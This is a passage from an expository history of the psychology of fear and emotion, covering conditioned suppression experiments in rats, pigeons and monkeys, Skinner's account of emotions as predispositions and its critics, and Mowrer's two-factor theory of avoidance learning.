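The three strongest shocks all produced almost complete suppression by the second day, so the ratio barely distinguished them. Extinction distinguished them somewhat better. Rats in the 0.49 group needed an average of six or seven noises without shock before they pressed normally again. In the 2.91 group, the average was at least 34, and four of the eight rats had not recovered after 40. The differences among the three strongest shocks were not statistically reliable, but the overall trend was. Annau and Kamin (1961) reported the relation between shock intensity and suppression in *The conditioned emotional response as a function of intensity of the US*.

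The weakest shock made the rats flinch, but they never slowed their pressing during the noise that signaled it. Annau then used the same shock as a punishment, delivering it for every press during the noise, and pressing fell quickly. These rats jumped back from the lever and almost immediately returned to try it again, without crouching or defecating as frightened rats do. This is further evidence against treating conditioned suppression as accidental punishment, since the shock reduced pressing when used as a punishment but not when the noise only signaled it. It also shows that an event can be unpleasant enough to change an animal's behavior without its signal producing this kind of anxiety.

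Strong shocks caused a different problem. Eight rats in the three strongest groups froze for at least one whole session, so both A and B were zero and the ratio could not be calculated. Annau scored them as completely suppressed. One of them did not press at all for the last eight days of pairings, but it started pressing again on the second day without shocks and stopped whenever the noise came on. This suggests that it had learned to fear the noise and not just the box, so Annau's scoring was reasonable for that rat. But the method works only on an animal calm enough between signals to keep pressing.

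### The same signal with different schedules

Blackman showed that the same signal and the same shock often produce substantially different suppression scores in the same rat, which shouldn't happen if suppression measures fear. He trained rats on two schedules that alternated within a session. Both delivered food about twice a minute, but one required fast pressing and the other slow pressing. One rat normally made 89 presses a minute on the fast schedule and 36 on the slow one. During a one-minute tone that ended in shock, it made 5 presses a minute on the fast schedule, about 6% of its usual rate, and 22 on the slow one, about 61%. The scoring formula can't explain this difference, because the order of the raw press rates also reversed during the tone.

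How often food arrives also affects suppression. David Lyon trained pigeons to peck for food that came about every minute on one schedule and about every four minutes on another. A signal that shock was coming suppressed pecking more when food came less often. In another experiment, pigeons had to peck 150 times for each delivery of food. If the signal began when they had just eaten, they stopped at once, but if they had already made more than 60 pecks, they carried on until they got the food and then stopped.

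Blackman found something similar in a rat for which food became available 5, 25 and 45 seconds into a one-minute signal. When the signal preceded a mild shock, the rat pressed long enough to get the first two deliveries. With a stronger shock, it stopped after the first, and with the strongest it stopped at once, even though food was only five seconds away. Suppression in these cases seems to depend on both the threat and the food, so it can't be a measure of the threat alone.

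The effect can reverse on one kind of schedule. Blackman rewarded rats only if they waited at least 15 seconds between presses, and a signal that preceded a mild shock made them press more. If the ratio measured fear, these rats would score as less afraid than rats with no fear at all. Blackman tentatively suggested that the rats filled the wait with small routines, and pressed too soon when the signal disrupted those routines. With stronger shocks, the signal suppressed pressing as usual.

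Blackman saw two ways to interpret such results. The signal may arouse different amounts of fear depending on what the animal is doing, or it may arouse the same fear, which then disrupts some activities more than others. We can't tell which is right from the ratio alone. The second interpretation seems more natural for the rat on two alternating schedules, since the tone and shock were the same on both, but nobody had an independent measure of the rat's fear.

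Researchers who use suppression to study classical conditioning have a good practical reply. They keep the food schedule the same for every group and vary only the signal or the shock, as Annau did, so the schedule can't explain a difference between groups. Suppression measured this way is orderly enough that Kamin wrote of its "surprising quantitative sensitivity", and psychologists later relied on it in the experiments on blocking and contingency that changed theories of learning. But this reply justifies only comparisons made under one schedule. A ratio of 0.20 in one laboratory may not mean the same amount of fear as 0.20 in another.

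### Signals of free food

In 1969, Nathan Azrin and Don Hake reported a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that suppression measures fear. They trained rats to press for food or water, then sounded a short signal that ended with free food, free water or rewarding brain stimulation. Pressing generally fell during the signal, whichever combination of rewards they used, an effect called positive conditioned suppression. Since rats also press less when a reward is coming, suppression alone can't show that a rat is afraid.

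Azrin and Hake concluded that suppression reflects a general emotional state, and that a signal of shock is only one way to produce it. A simpler possibility is that the rat leaves the lever to wait by the food cup. Most researchers who looked for this did not see it, according to Blackman, though it remains a plausible explanation for some experiments. The length of the signal also matters. Donald Meltzer and Jerry Brahlek found that a 12-second signal of food suppressed rats' pressing, while a 120-second signal increased it.

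People who regard suppression before shock as anxiety can reply that it may look like suppression before food but have a different cause. Klaus Miczek tested this in 1973 with chlordiazepoxide, a tranquilizer. The drug reduced suppression during a signal of shock but not during a signal of food. It did not grossly change the rats' normal rate of pressing, so it is unlikely that the drug merely made them more active. This is the best evidence in Blackman's review that an emotion specific to threat contributes to suppression before shock.

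Other drug studies were much less consistent. A dose of reserpine, another tranquilizer, reliably reduced suppression when the shock was 0.8 milliamperes but not when it was 1.0. William Kinnard's team found no clear effect of tranquilizers and concluded that conditioned suppression is not a model of anxiety. Oakley Ray got essentially similar results but concluded that it is a model of anxiety, and that tranquilizers therefore don't act specifically on anxiety. Both conclusions fit the data, because Kinnard's team assumed that the drugs work on anxiety, while Ray assumed that the test measures it.

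### Freezing, hunger and heart rate

Rats often freeze when they expect a shock, and a frozen rat can't press a lever, so suppression might be an indirect measure of freezing. Bouton and Bolles (1980), in *Conditioned fear assessed by freezing and by the suppression of three different baselines*, watched rats while a signal of shock interrupted their lever pressing for food, licking of sugar water or free movement. In all three cases, rats that froze more also showed more suppression.

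Freezing can't fully explain the suppression, however. In *Lesions of Periaqueductal Gray Dissociate-Conditioned Freezing From Conditioned Suppression Behavior in Rats*, Amorapanth, Nader and LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone and then damaged the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. The rats no longer froze at the tone, but it suppressed their lever pressing as much as before. By contrast, *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus* (2015) found that damage to the amygdala impaired both freezing and the suppression of licking. The two reactions therefore seem to depend on a shared process in the amygdala and on separate routes beyond it, roughly as one would expect if a single state can be expressed in several ways.

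Chu and colleagues filmed 24 rats to see what they do when they stop seeking food. The rats poked their noses into a port for food while sounds signaled that a shock would, might or would not follow, and the researchers labeled 86,400 frames by hand. The rats froze most often early in the sound that always preceded shock. As the shock approached, they also ran, jumped and reared up. How much a rat froze did not predict how much its food seeking fell, though 24 animals are too few to rule out a modest link. The researchers could not assign 40–50% of the frames to any specific behavior, and they used a fairly weak shock, which probably allowed more movement than usual.

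Estes later proposed that the signal reduces the effect of hunger, so that food temporarily matters less to the animal. J. R. Millenson and Peter de Villiers supported a similar view with rats that could press one lever for a short drink of milk or another for a drink three times as long. The rats already preferred the longer drink, and their preference became stronger during a signal of shock. Interference with movement alone would not obviously produce that change. They also found proportionally more suppression in rats that had just eaten. Blackman objected that the theory is too easy to fit to any result, because it can explain any amount of pressing during the signal by assuming that the rat's motivation was strong or weak enough to produce it. The theory needs a separate measure of motivation, and the evidence from animals' choices between schedules fits it only in part.

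The most direct way to check suppression as a measure of fear is to compare it with bodily signs of fear. Crouching and defecation are common early in training, but suppression seems to continue after they have mostly disappeared. In 1969, Brady and two colleagues recorded heart rate and blood pressure in rhesus monkeys during a three-minute signal of shock. The monkeys stopped pressing before their heart rate or blood pressure changed reliably. Later, one monkey pressed almost normally in the first minute of the signal and hardly at all in the last two, but its heart rate and blood pressure did not follow this pattern. In another monkey, heart rate appeared to change in the opposite direction to suppression. Brady's team concluded that the suppression and the changes in heart rate and blood pressure did not cause each other.

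This counts strongly against the idea that a racing heart, or any other single bodily reaction, makes the animal stop pressing. It is weaker evidence that suppression fails to measure fear, because the bodily signs did not agree with one another either, and the monkeys' two blood pressure readings often moved in different directions. Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon argued in 1967 that lever pressing might turn out to be a more sensitive measure of classical conditioning than the reflexes traditionally recorded, which they called "somewhat ironic". Kamin, Charles Brimer and Abraham Black had already used this sensitivity in 1963 to test how far a warning signal still suppressed pressing for food in rats that had learned to avoid the shock.

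## 1945–1978: Skinner on emotions as predispositions and as fictional causes

Heart rate, freezing and lever pressing do not always change together in a frightened animal, so it is hard to say which of them is the fear. Skinner thought none of them was. In his first book, in 1938, he treated an emotion as a change in the strength of many kinds of behavior at once, and in 1953 he devoted a chapter of *Science and Human Behavior* to the idea. There he called emotions "fictional causes" and denied that anybody runs away because of fear. This seems to conflict with his other claim in the chapter, that words such as "afraid" and "angry" describe a real predisposition, a raised or lowered probability of a whole group of responses.

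In one of Skinner's examples, someone criticizes an employee's work, which "makes him mad", and he slams a door. In the everyday explanation, the criticism caused anger and the anger caused the slam. For Skinner, calling the employee angry means that the criticism has made him more likely to slam doors, kick the cat, speak curtly to colleagues and watch a boxing match with special interest. The slam is one of the things the word "angry" covers, so anger can't be a separate event that produced it, just as a heat wave can't cause the hot days that make it up.

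### Why glands and faces don't identify an emotion

Psychologists had long looked for something that sets emotions apart from other states. Elizabeth Duffy's *Emotion* (1934) lists their proposals, including activity of the internal organs, intensity of arousal, disorganized behavior and the content of consciousness. She concluded that none of them worked.

Skinner thought the reactions of the glands and internal muscles were a poor way to identify emotions, because they are much the same in different emotions and also occur during exercise or in a cold wind. A lie detector records such reactions, so it detects the emotional effect of doing something that has been punished before, not dishonesty itself. Facial expressions are no better, because actors produce them at will and each culture shapes them differently. In 1938, he had asked why weeping over a bruised shin counts as emotional when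 weeping from a cinder in the eye does not.

Ordinary people identify emotions fairly consistently without seeing a person's face or taking his pulse. A reader can tell from a letter, for example, that its writer was angry. Skinner inferred that people go by changes in what someone is likely to do. He found a simple case in an experiment by Bousfield and Sherif, who fired a shot while hungry chickens and guinea pigs were eating and timed how long they took to start again. The shot must also have startled the animals, but Skinner counted only the interrupted eating as the emotional change. He and Estes later measured anxiety similarly, by the drop in lever pressing.

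Donald Hebb reported some independent support for Skinner's approach in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946). For two years, the staff of a chimpanzee laboratory tried to describe their animals' temperaments without using human emotion words, and produced an almost endless list of separate acts with no apparent order. Everyday emotion words gave newcomers a practical guide to handling each animal. Hebb suggested starting from the everyday categories and working out which patterns of behavior they depend on, which is close to what Skinner attempted.

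### What an angry man is likely to do

In Skinner's account, an angry man is more likely than usual to strike, insult or otherwise injure someone, and less likely to help, comfort or make love. A frightened man is more likely to run away, hide or cover his eyes, and less likely to enter unfamiliar places. Either man may do none of these things, just as a hungry man may go without eating. Skinner recommended adjectives such as "angry" over nouns such as "anger" because people tend to look for a thing that a noun names.

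Hitting, insulting and slamming doors are different actions that all do damage. Skinner proposed that damage reinforces an angry person much as food reinforces a hungry one. Some of this behavior is inborn, since animals of some species bite and claw before they could have learned to, and conditioning adds the rest. For example, if one child hits another and the crying that follows reinforces the attack, the first child may learn other ways to make the other cry, such as teasing, taking toys and calling names. In Watson's account, conditioning only gave an old reaction a new trigger, but in Skinner's it also adds new behavior to the emotion.

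Later experiments gave this idea some support. In 1965, Nathan Azrin and two colleagues found that monkeys receiving electric shocks would pull a chain to get a ball they could bite. The chance to attack had apparently become a reinforcer, although biting a ball is quite different from enjoying an opponent's injury.

Skinner used the term "emotional operation" for an event that changes how probable certain behaviors are. Loud noise often induces fear, for example, and restraint may induce rage. Losing an accustomed reward produces the kind of rage that people call frustration. Azrin's group found in 1966 that pigeons often attacked a nearby bird when their pecks stopped producing food. But Skinner warned against treating every frustration as the same emotion. A missing pen, a bolted door and a deaf listener all interrupt what someone is doing, but their effects may differ as much as the circumstances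 do. He saw loneliness as a mild frustration in which a person who is used to conversation has nobody to talk to.

The operation that leads to a behavior also separates emotion from drives such as hunger, even when the behavior is the same. In Skinner's example from 1938, a mother rat that kills and eats her young is acting from hunger, while one that kills them after a move to disturbing new quarters but doesn't eat them is acting emotionally. He thought the distinction was thin and was willing to drop it whenever it stopped being convenient.

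Through conditioning, ordinary things can come to act as emotional operations. Skinner suggested that when a friend dies without warning, everyday surroundings come to arouse anxiety because no particular event preceded the death. The person is left with a lasting sense that something is about to happen. If the friend dies after a long illness, the anxiety should return mainly when another friend falls ill. This prediction is testable, but Skinner gave no evidence for it.

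Skinner called a mood a kind of second-order probability, the probability that an event will make someone more prone to a certain reaction. Suppose a man normally becomes more likely to snap at people after one in ten minor annoyances. In an irritable mood, the figure might be six in ten. He isn't yet angry, but he is more easily angered. A disposition, such as being mean, is the same kind of probability over a longer period.

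### The fear of dead birds and the neglected business

Skinner imagined a man with a phobia of dead birds. When the man unexpectedly sees one, he turns pale and sweats. Conditioned reflexes would describe the phobia completely if nothing else happened, but he also turns away or calls for someone to remove the bird. If he is at dinner, he eats more slowly or stops. He jokes less, jumps at noises and looks around carefully when he enters a new place. He may mistake an old hat on the ground for a dead bird, which sets off the whole pattern again. Skinner concluded that a complete account of the phobia would have to describe everything the man does, though nobody could finish such a description. This broader view of emotion fits Albert's varied reactions to the rat better than the word "reflex" did.

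Skinner's other main example is a man who neglects his business while he is worried. In Skinner's view, the neglect is part of the pattern that the word "anxiety" names, so anxiety does not cause it. Its cause is whatever produced the pattern. A man absorbed in a love affair may neglect his business in the same way because of different circumstances. In either case, Skinner wrote, we must change the circumstances to end the neglect.

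Skinner did allow that an emotion could cause an ulcer. The digestive system's reactions are part of the emotional pattern, and they can produce an ulcer, which is not part of it. He thought an emotion could also cause a cracked skull, if the injury came from reckless behavior.

### Feelings and the common reason

The chapter says little about what it is like to feel angry. Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, had already tried to explain how people learn to talk about such things. A child learns the word "red" from adults who see the same red objects and can correct mistakes. Adults can't check a child's pain in this way, so they supply the word "hurts" when they see a scraped knee or hear crying. People also carry words over from public things to private ones, as when someone who knows that needles are sharp calls a pain sharp. Skinner thought people could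 learn words for private events only in these ways, and that this explains why they have never settled on a uniform vocabulary for them.

A child would therefore learn "angry" from adults who see hitting and shouting, and would only later use the word for a feeling with no outward sign. That seems plausible, and it would help explain why people are sometimes unsure whether they are angry or hurt. But a theory of how the word gets its meaning doesn't settle whether the feeling affects what the person does.

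Skinner denied that feeling angry causes a person to act angrily. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he wrote that a person "acts and feels angry for a common reason", and in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he placed that reason in the environment. On this view, feeling angry is like a barometer falling before a storm. Low pressure causes both the fall and the storm, so holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

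### Does naming a tendency explain anything?

If anger is a tendency to hit people, then "he hit him because he was angry" seems to explain nothing. Philosophers compare such explanations to a joke in a Molière play, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Skinner accepted this criticism, which was one of his reasons for calling emotions fictional causes.

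He probably accepted too much of it. Saying that a window broke because it was brittle tells us that the blow need not have been hard, and that other panes from the same batch may break easily too. Similarly, if we know that a man neglects his business because he is anxious and not because he is in love, we can guess how he sleeps and what he will want to talk about. *Understanding the Types of Language in Behavioural Science* (Place, 2022) describes the philosopher Ullin Place's distinction between molar explanations, which cite a disposition of the whole person or thing, and molecular explanations, which cite the properties of its parts. An account of the glass's structure would explain why the window was brittle, but it would still be true that the window broke because it was brittle.

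Michael Scriven also defended everyday explanations in *Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (1956), a volume he edited with Herbert Feigl. Skinner had written that "he eats" and "he is hungry" describe a single set of facts. They describe different facts, since a guest may take a second helping out of politeness and a hungry man may be fasting.

### The list that nobody can finish

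Skinner described an angry man in both his 1938 and 1953 books, but the descriptions are quite different. In the 1938 book, the man greets an acquaintance dully, gives him a weak handshake and avoids him if possible. In the 1953 book, he is likely to strike and insult people. Both descriptions are believable, which raises the question of what else an angry man is likely to do.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, writing separately in 1957, explained why no such list can be complete. What people do because of one mental state depends on their other beliefs and aims. Most people who expect rain look for shelter, but Geach gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in a marketplace as a penance and would have stayed there waiting for a shower if he had expected one. Nobody could tell from his behavior that he expected rain without knowing what he wanted. Similarly, an angry employee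 who wants revenge may praise his manager if he believes the praise will encourage her to make a disastrous decision. Adding "if he believes that praise will harm her" to the list would help, but it would bring back the mental terms that the list was meant to replace.

A behaviorist has a good answer to the complaint that angry acts look different from one another, which is that Skinner grouped operant behavior by its effects rather than by its movements. The group can therefore include actions that nobody has thought of yet, and warm praise belongs with hitting if both do damage.

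It works less well when an action doesn't have its usual effect. Suppose the praise leads the manager to make an excellent decision. The employee was still acting out of anger, although he did her no harm. A behaviorist could say that similar actions harmed people in the past, but the employee may never have tried anything like it. His flattery is connected to hitting because he expected it to cause harm.

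### Anger and pain that never show

Hilary Putnam attacked behaviorism from another direction in 1963. He imagined "super-Spartans", people who have trained themselves to suppress every wince and cry. They feel pain and dislike it, but show it only by calmly saying so. He then imagined people who never admit to being in pain. If such people are possible, pain can't be the same thing as pain behavior or a tendency towards it. Putnam compared pain to polio, which doctors first recognized by its symptoms. The word "polio" refers to the disease that causes those symptoms, so a patient can have polio without the usual symptoms.

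This objection mostly misses Skinner's account of pain, because he regarded pain as a private event and never claimed that it consists of wincing. It applies better to the doctrine McGinn defines in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, that mental states are dispositions to observable behavior. Skinner's definition of emotion is much closer to that doctrine, but he could still say that an angry super-Spartan is predisposed to hit people and that training holds the predisposition in check. This reply is reasonable if the anger would show when the training failed, for example when the Spartan was drunk or exhausted.

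But Putnam could stipulate that the predisposition would not affect the man's behavior in any circumstances. Skinner would then have to conclude that the man isn't angry, whatever he feels. Owens (2014) defends a view of beliefs, desires and character traits that includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. If we extended this view to emotions, it would avoid that result, but it would also give up the restriction to what other people can observe. The problem doesn't matter much for studying real animals and people, whose emotions usually affect their behavior somehow, but it does show that Skinner offered a way of detecting anger rather than a full account of what anger is.

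### Mental terms under other names

In his 1959 review of Skinner's book on language, Noam Chomsky argued more broadly that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in an experiment with a rat and a lever, but not in Skinner's accounts of everyday life. There, either Skinner's claims were plainly false or the terms were just vague replacements for ordinary mental words. To say that something reinforces a person may mean only that he wants it or likes it. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), Chomsky called Skinner's later speculations "devoid of scientific content".

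Skinner's theory of anger is open to this charge. He grouped insults with blows because both inflict damage. A blow does physical damage, but an insult usually hurts only someone who understands it and minds it. If "damage" includes hurt feelings, the definition of anger depends on the victim's emotions.

Dennett developed the criticism in "Skinner Skinned", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). Skinner had explained why a robbery victim hands over his wallet by saying that this reduces a threat. Dennett pointed out that most people have never been robbed, so nobody has reinforced them for handing over wallets. Their experience of threats may even have taught them to apologize instead. Skinner would have to say that the victim had some earlier experience that was similar in the right way, but the only evidence for it is that the theory requires it. Dennett compared this to explaining that opium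 puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power, except that Skinner placed the empty explanation in the person's past instead of inside him. Many different histories could have led the victim to give up the wallet. All of them would have taught him something, such as that people with guns should get what they ask for, and Skinner had no way to say this without mentioning what the victim knows.

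Dennett made a similar point with two chess programs that adjust how they evaluate positions according to their results. Suppose they play each other all night and nobody records the games. In the morning, a good player can still predict many of their moves by assuming they will choose strong ones. A follower of Skinner can't use his theory to predict the moves, because he doesn't know the programs' history of reinforcement. He could make the same predictions as the chess player and then claim that the programs must have been reinforced for similar moves, but his theory would have contributed nothing to them.

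Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, defended this sort of interpretation by comparing it to geophysics, which also uses laboratory principles to explain events that can't be observed or repeated. The comparison is partly fair, since it would be unreasonable to demand a complete record of anyone's life. But a geophysicist's principles usually limit what could have happened underground. Skinner seldom said in advance which past situations would count as similar to a new one, so almost any behavior could fit his interpretation.

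Ullin Place, who remained a behaviorist, replied differently, arguing that Dennett had damaged Skinner's reasons for avoiding mental terms but left Skinner's analysis of behavior mostly intact. In *Conceptual analysis and the behaviourist repudiation of mentalism*, Place gave his own reason for avoiding such terms in science, which is that mental explanations rely on quoting what people have said or might be expected to say. This is a real problem with animals, which don't speak, but a weaker reason to avoid mental terms with people, whose words are often good evidence of what they will do.

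### Is the middle link idle?

Skinner's claim that an emotion is a coordinated change in many tendencies survives most of these objections. It explains why no single response is a reliable sign of fear, and it gives researchers a reason to measure several. It may also make descriptions simpler. If insults, restraint and missed rewards each affect four kinds of aggressive behavior, describing every effect separately takes 3 × 4 = 12 relations. If all three events act through one state, it takes only 3 + 4 = 7. Neal Miller made this kind of argument about thirst in 1959. The shorter description is justified only if the four kinds of behavior rise and fall together whichever event sets them off, and Skinner doubted that they always do. He wrote that the anger produced by one circumstance may not be the same as the anger produced by another. Brain damage that stops rats from freezing at a tone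 without changing how much the tone suppresses their lever pressing also suggests that the coordination is partial.

Whatever lies between the event and the behavior could still affect the behavior. Skinner was right that it helps little to hear that a man's trouble is anxiety if nobody says what caused the anxiety. But explaining anger by its causes doesn't make it a fiction. Similarly, Dennett pointed out that physicists can explain the colors of an American flag in terms of colorless atoms, but the flag is still red, white and blue. He also noted that geneticists made progress for years while defining a gene only as whatever passes on a trait, before anyone knew what genes were. The word "anger" could also be a placeholder for something not yet understood.

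Skinner's chapter contains evidence against his view that only the circumstances are worth changing. He mentioned that a drug that reduces the responses typical of fear would be valuable to soldiers in battle. Such a drug would change the soldier while leaving the battle as it was. The tranquilizer that reduced rats' suppression before a shock worked the same way.

These drugs show that a bodily state between the event and the behavior matters, but not that the feeling does. A drug might calm a soldier's behavior and dull his fear separately, as a change in air pressure affects both the weather and the barometer. To test whether the feeling matters, a researcher would have to change it without changing anything else that could affect the behavior. Nobody could do that in 1953 or 1978, although researchers have since become much better at altering internal states in experiments.

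## 1939–1960: Mowrer's two-factor theory, from fear to hope, relief and disappointment

Skinner treated fear as an inactive link between an event and an animal's response to it. Over the same years, O. Hobart Mowrer argued that fear drives an animal to act and that a drop in fear reinforces whatever the animal has just done. He needed fear to play both roles to solve a puzzle about avoidance.

A dog that has received shocks after a tone can learn to jump a barrier when it hears the tone. If jumping cancels the shock, a well-trained dog hardly ever gets one. Something must reinforce the jump, but nothing seems to follow it except the absence of a shock, and the dog also gets no shock after sitting or scratching at other times. Behaviorists could not accept the everyday explanation that the dog jumps to prevent the shock, because it made an event that had not happened the cause of behavior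 (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015, *Avoidance learning*).

Bekhterev and Watson had sidestepped the puzzle by treating avoidance as a conditioned reflex. Bekhterev's dogs lifted a leg at a signal that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, while an avoidance response prevents the shock. Each successful avoidance therefore presents the signal without the shock, which is the procedure for extinction, so a conditioned reflex should weaken every time it succeeds.

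### From anxiety to two kinds of learning

Mowrer joined Clark Hull's group at Yale in the 1930s and underwent psychoanalysis there for depression. Gondra (2007), in *O.H. Mowrer (1907-1982)*, traces the influence of both Hull and Freud in Mowrer's 1939 paper on anxiety. Mowrer took from Freud the idea that reminders of a past trauma arouse an unpleasant state, which sets off defenses against it, and from Hull the idea that a response gains strength when it reduces a drive. He proposed that anxiety is the conditioned form of the reaction to pain, and that reducing anxiety reinforces behavior just as food does for a hungry animal.

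A reduction in fear supplied the missing consequence that could reinforce avoidance. Someone who dreads opening a letter may put it in a drawer and feel better at once. Whatever the letter contains, that immediate improvement can reinforce putting letters in drawers.

But Mowrer had not explained how the anxiety is learned. In Hull's theory, all learning depended on drive reduction, but a warning signal comes before the start of a shock, when the animal's distress increases. Pavlov's account explained this learning better, since it only required the signal and the shock to occur together, but it did not easily explain the avoidance response, which often looks nothing like the reaction to shock. In 1946, Mowrer and Robert Lamoreaux showed that rats could learn one movement to prevent a shock and a different one to end it. They concluded that the signal produces fear, which can motivate various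 actions.

In 1947, Mowrer decided there must be two kinds of learning. In "sign learning", an animal acquires emotions, attitudes and meanings simply because events occur together. In "solution learning", it acquires skilled actions because of their effects. He assigned sign learning to the autonomic nervous system, which controls the glands and internal organs, and solution learning to the central nervous system. Fear links the two kinds of learning, and Weiss (2014), in *The Instrumentally Derived Incentive-Motivational Function*, quotes Mowrer's claim that the "emotional state provides the motivation, or problem", which the animal's action then solves.

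Neal Miller, another member of the Yale group, held that the single principle of drive reduction also explained how fear is learned. Krypotos and colleagues think Mowrer's version fitted the data better.

### One trial in a shuttle box

A shuttle box has two compartments with a barrier between them. Overmier and Payne (1971), in *Facilitation of instrumental avoidance learning by prior appetitive Pavlovian conditioning*, used one in which a gate rose, a tone started, and a shock came through the floor 10 seconds later. If the dog crossed the barrier within the 10 seconds, the tone stopped and no shock came. If it crossed later, it ended both. Mowrer's theory divides the learning like this:

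1. On the early trials, the dog waits through the tone and gets shocked. The tone comes to arouse fear because it has signaled the shock. This is classical conditioning.
2. The dog scrambles over the barrier, which ends the shock. This is ordinary negative reinforcement of an escape response, and it makes crossing a likely thing to do when the dog is distressed.
3. On a later trial, the tone makes the dog afraid before any shock arrives. Fear now acts as a drive, and the dog crosses early.
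4. The tone stops and the fear subsides, which reinforces crossing. This is operant conditioning, again through negative reinforcement.

The absence of the shock plays no part in the fourth step. Mowrer regarded it as a by-product. He thought the dog was escaping from a tone that frightens it now, not avoiding a future shock.

If the dog jumps to escape the tone, as in Mowrer's theory, it should matter a lot when the tone stops, whereas the timing should hardly matter if the dog jumps to prevent the shock, as in the everyday explanation. Mowrer and Lamoreaux had already found in 1942 that animals learned avoidance better when their response ended the signal immediately than when the signal ran for a fixed time.

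In 1956, Leon Kamin separated the two consequences of crossing a shuttle box during the signal, which were ending the signal and preventing the shock. He trained four groups of rats. For one group, crossing did both. For the second, it only ended the signal, and for the third, it only prevented the shock. For the fourth, it did neither. Rats that controlled both events avoided most often, and rats that controlled neither avoided least. The two groups that controlled only one event fell in between, at roughly similar levels.

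Ending the signal helped, as Mowrer predicted, but preventing the shock helped too. A defender of the theory could reply that rats that ended the signal but still got shocked received the shock soon after crossing, which would punish crossing. For rats that only prevented the shock, the signal did stop eventually, so their fear presumably fell a little late, and delayed reinforcement still works to some extent. These replies are plausible, but they also mean that Kamin's results can't show that fear reduction is the only reinforcer.

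### Miller's white compartment

Miller's 1948 experiment, which Brown describes in detail in *The Motivation of Behavior*, did the most to persuade psychologists that fear works like a drive. Miller shocked 25 rats in the white compartment of a box and let them run through an open door to the black compartment. Then he turned off the shock for good and closed the door. A rat could now open it only by turning a small wheel above it, which none of them had needed to do before. If a rat didn't turn the wheel within 100 seconds, Miller took it out until the next trial.

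Thirteen rats learned to turn the wheel, and did so faster and faster. Miller then disconnected the wheel and made the door open when a rat pressed a bar. The same 13 rats gave up the wheel and learned to press the bar, still without further shock. The other 12 never turned the wheel often enough at the start, and Miller thought their fear had extinguished before they could learn.

An animal that learns a new response must be getting something for it. These rats got no food and escaped no shock, so their only reward was getting out of the white compartment. But they might have wanted to leave for reasons other than learned fear, since rats generally prefer dark places to bright ones. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* reports an experiment in which some rats were trained to escape from white to black and others from black to white. After the shocks stopped, the escape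 response took nearly twice as many trials to extinguish in the rats escaping from white. Some of the aversion to white in Miller's experiment was therefore probably not learned.

Judson Brown and Alfred Jacobs raised another possibility in 1949. Miller's rats had got used to running through an open door, so the closed one may have frustrated them, and getting through it may have relieved frustration rather than fear. Brown and Jacobs designed an experiment to rule this out. They used a box with two black sides and gave eight rats 22 inescapable shocks, half on each side, each paired with a tone and blinking light. They opened a door only after this training, and the rats could then jump a low hurdle to turn off the tone and light. These rats jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials, while eight rats that had never been shocked got slower over the 40 trials.

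In 1954, Harry Kalish varied the amount of fear by giving rats 1, 3, 9 or 27 pairings of a signal with shock, followed by 0, 3, 9 or 27 presentations of the signal alone. Rats given more pairings learned more quickly to jump a hurdle to turn off the signal, and even one pairing seemed to have some effect. Rats given more presentations of the signal alone learned more slowly. A preference for the dark or frustration at a closed door would not easily explain this pattern.

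Brown pointed out that the rats jumped faster even though their fear was presumably extinguishing on every trial, since the experimenters gave no shocks while the rats were learning to jump. The speed of the response therefore can't directly measure how afraid a rat is at that moment. Later experiments found a much wider gap between fear and avoidance.

### Whether the drive has to be fear

Unlike Watson and Skinner, Mowrer thought that animals consciously feel fear and that this feeling is a cause of their behavior. His and Miller's experiments support the claim about causation better than the claim about consciousness. They show that pairing a signal with shock leaves the animal in a condition that makes the end of the signal reinforcing. A follower of Skinner could say, without mentioning fear, that the signal has become aversive and that its removal reinforces behavior, and Miller's results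 don't rule out this description.

The best reason to talk about a state is that the same signal has several effects. Brown, Kalish and Farber tested one of these effects in 1951. They reasoned that fear, as a drive, should energize behavior, so a frightened rat should startle more at a sudden noise. They paired a buzzer and light with shock seven times a day for four days, and on other trials fired a toy pistol while the buzzer and light were on. The rats jumped harder at the shot as the pairings accumulated. Control rats, which received the same stimuli with different timing, did not. When the shocks stopped, the jumps became smaller, but their size partly recovered after a day's rest.

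In 1952, John Meryman found that 46 hours without food also made rats startle more, though fear had a much larger effect. Rats that were both hungry and afraid startled most. Hunger and fear seemed to add to the same general arousal, as the Yale group's idea of drive implied.

But fear does not energize every behavior. It makes rats press a lever less, and Abram Amsel found that it made thirsty rats drink less while they defecated more. Brown proposed that fear brings out new responses that interfere with drinking. That is probably right, but it makes the drive theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain a decrease in any behavior by saying that fear energized a competing response. Researchers can use the theory to predict what a frightened rat will do only if they know in advance which response will be strongest. Startle is a good test partly because few other responses compete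 with it.

### Four states and two directions

In *Learning theory and behavior* (1960), Mowrer gave up the idea that emotions and actions come from different kinds of learning, and held instead that all learning is classical conditioning of emotions. He kept the name "two-factor theory", but the two factors were now two kinds of reinforcement. Incremental reinforcement raises drive, as when a shock starts, and decremental reinforcement lowers it, as when a shock ends or a hungry animal gets food. A signal of either kind comes to arouse an emotion, and when the signal stops, an opposite emotion follows.

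| What the signal has come before | Signal begins | Signal ends and nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmful, such as shock | Fear: drive rises | Relief: drive falls |
| Something rewarding, such as food | Hope: drive falls | Disappointment: drive rises |

For example, a patient waiting for a painful procedure feels fear when a nurse's footsteps approach the door, and relief when they pass by. If the same patient is waiting for a friend to call with good news, a ringing phone arouses hope, and disappointment follows if the caller is someone else.

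The revision also changed how Mowrer explained action, which he now attributed to the emotions aroused by an animal's own movements. When a rat presses a lever, it feels its muscles and joints move, sees its paw approach the lever and hears the click. If food follows, these sensations become signals of food and arouse hope. The next time the rat begins to reach, the first sensations of reaching arouse some hope, and it carries on. If shock follows instead, the same sensations arouse fear the next time, and the rat stops partway, which brings relief.

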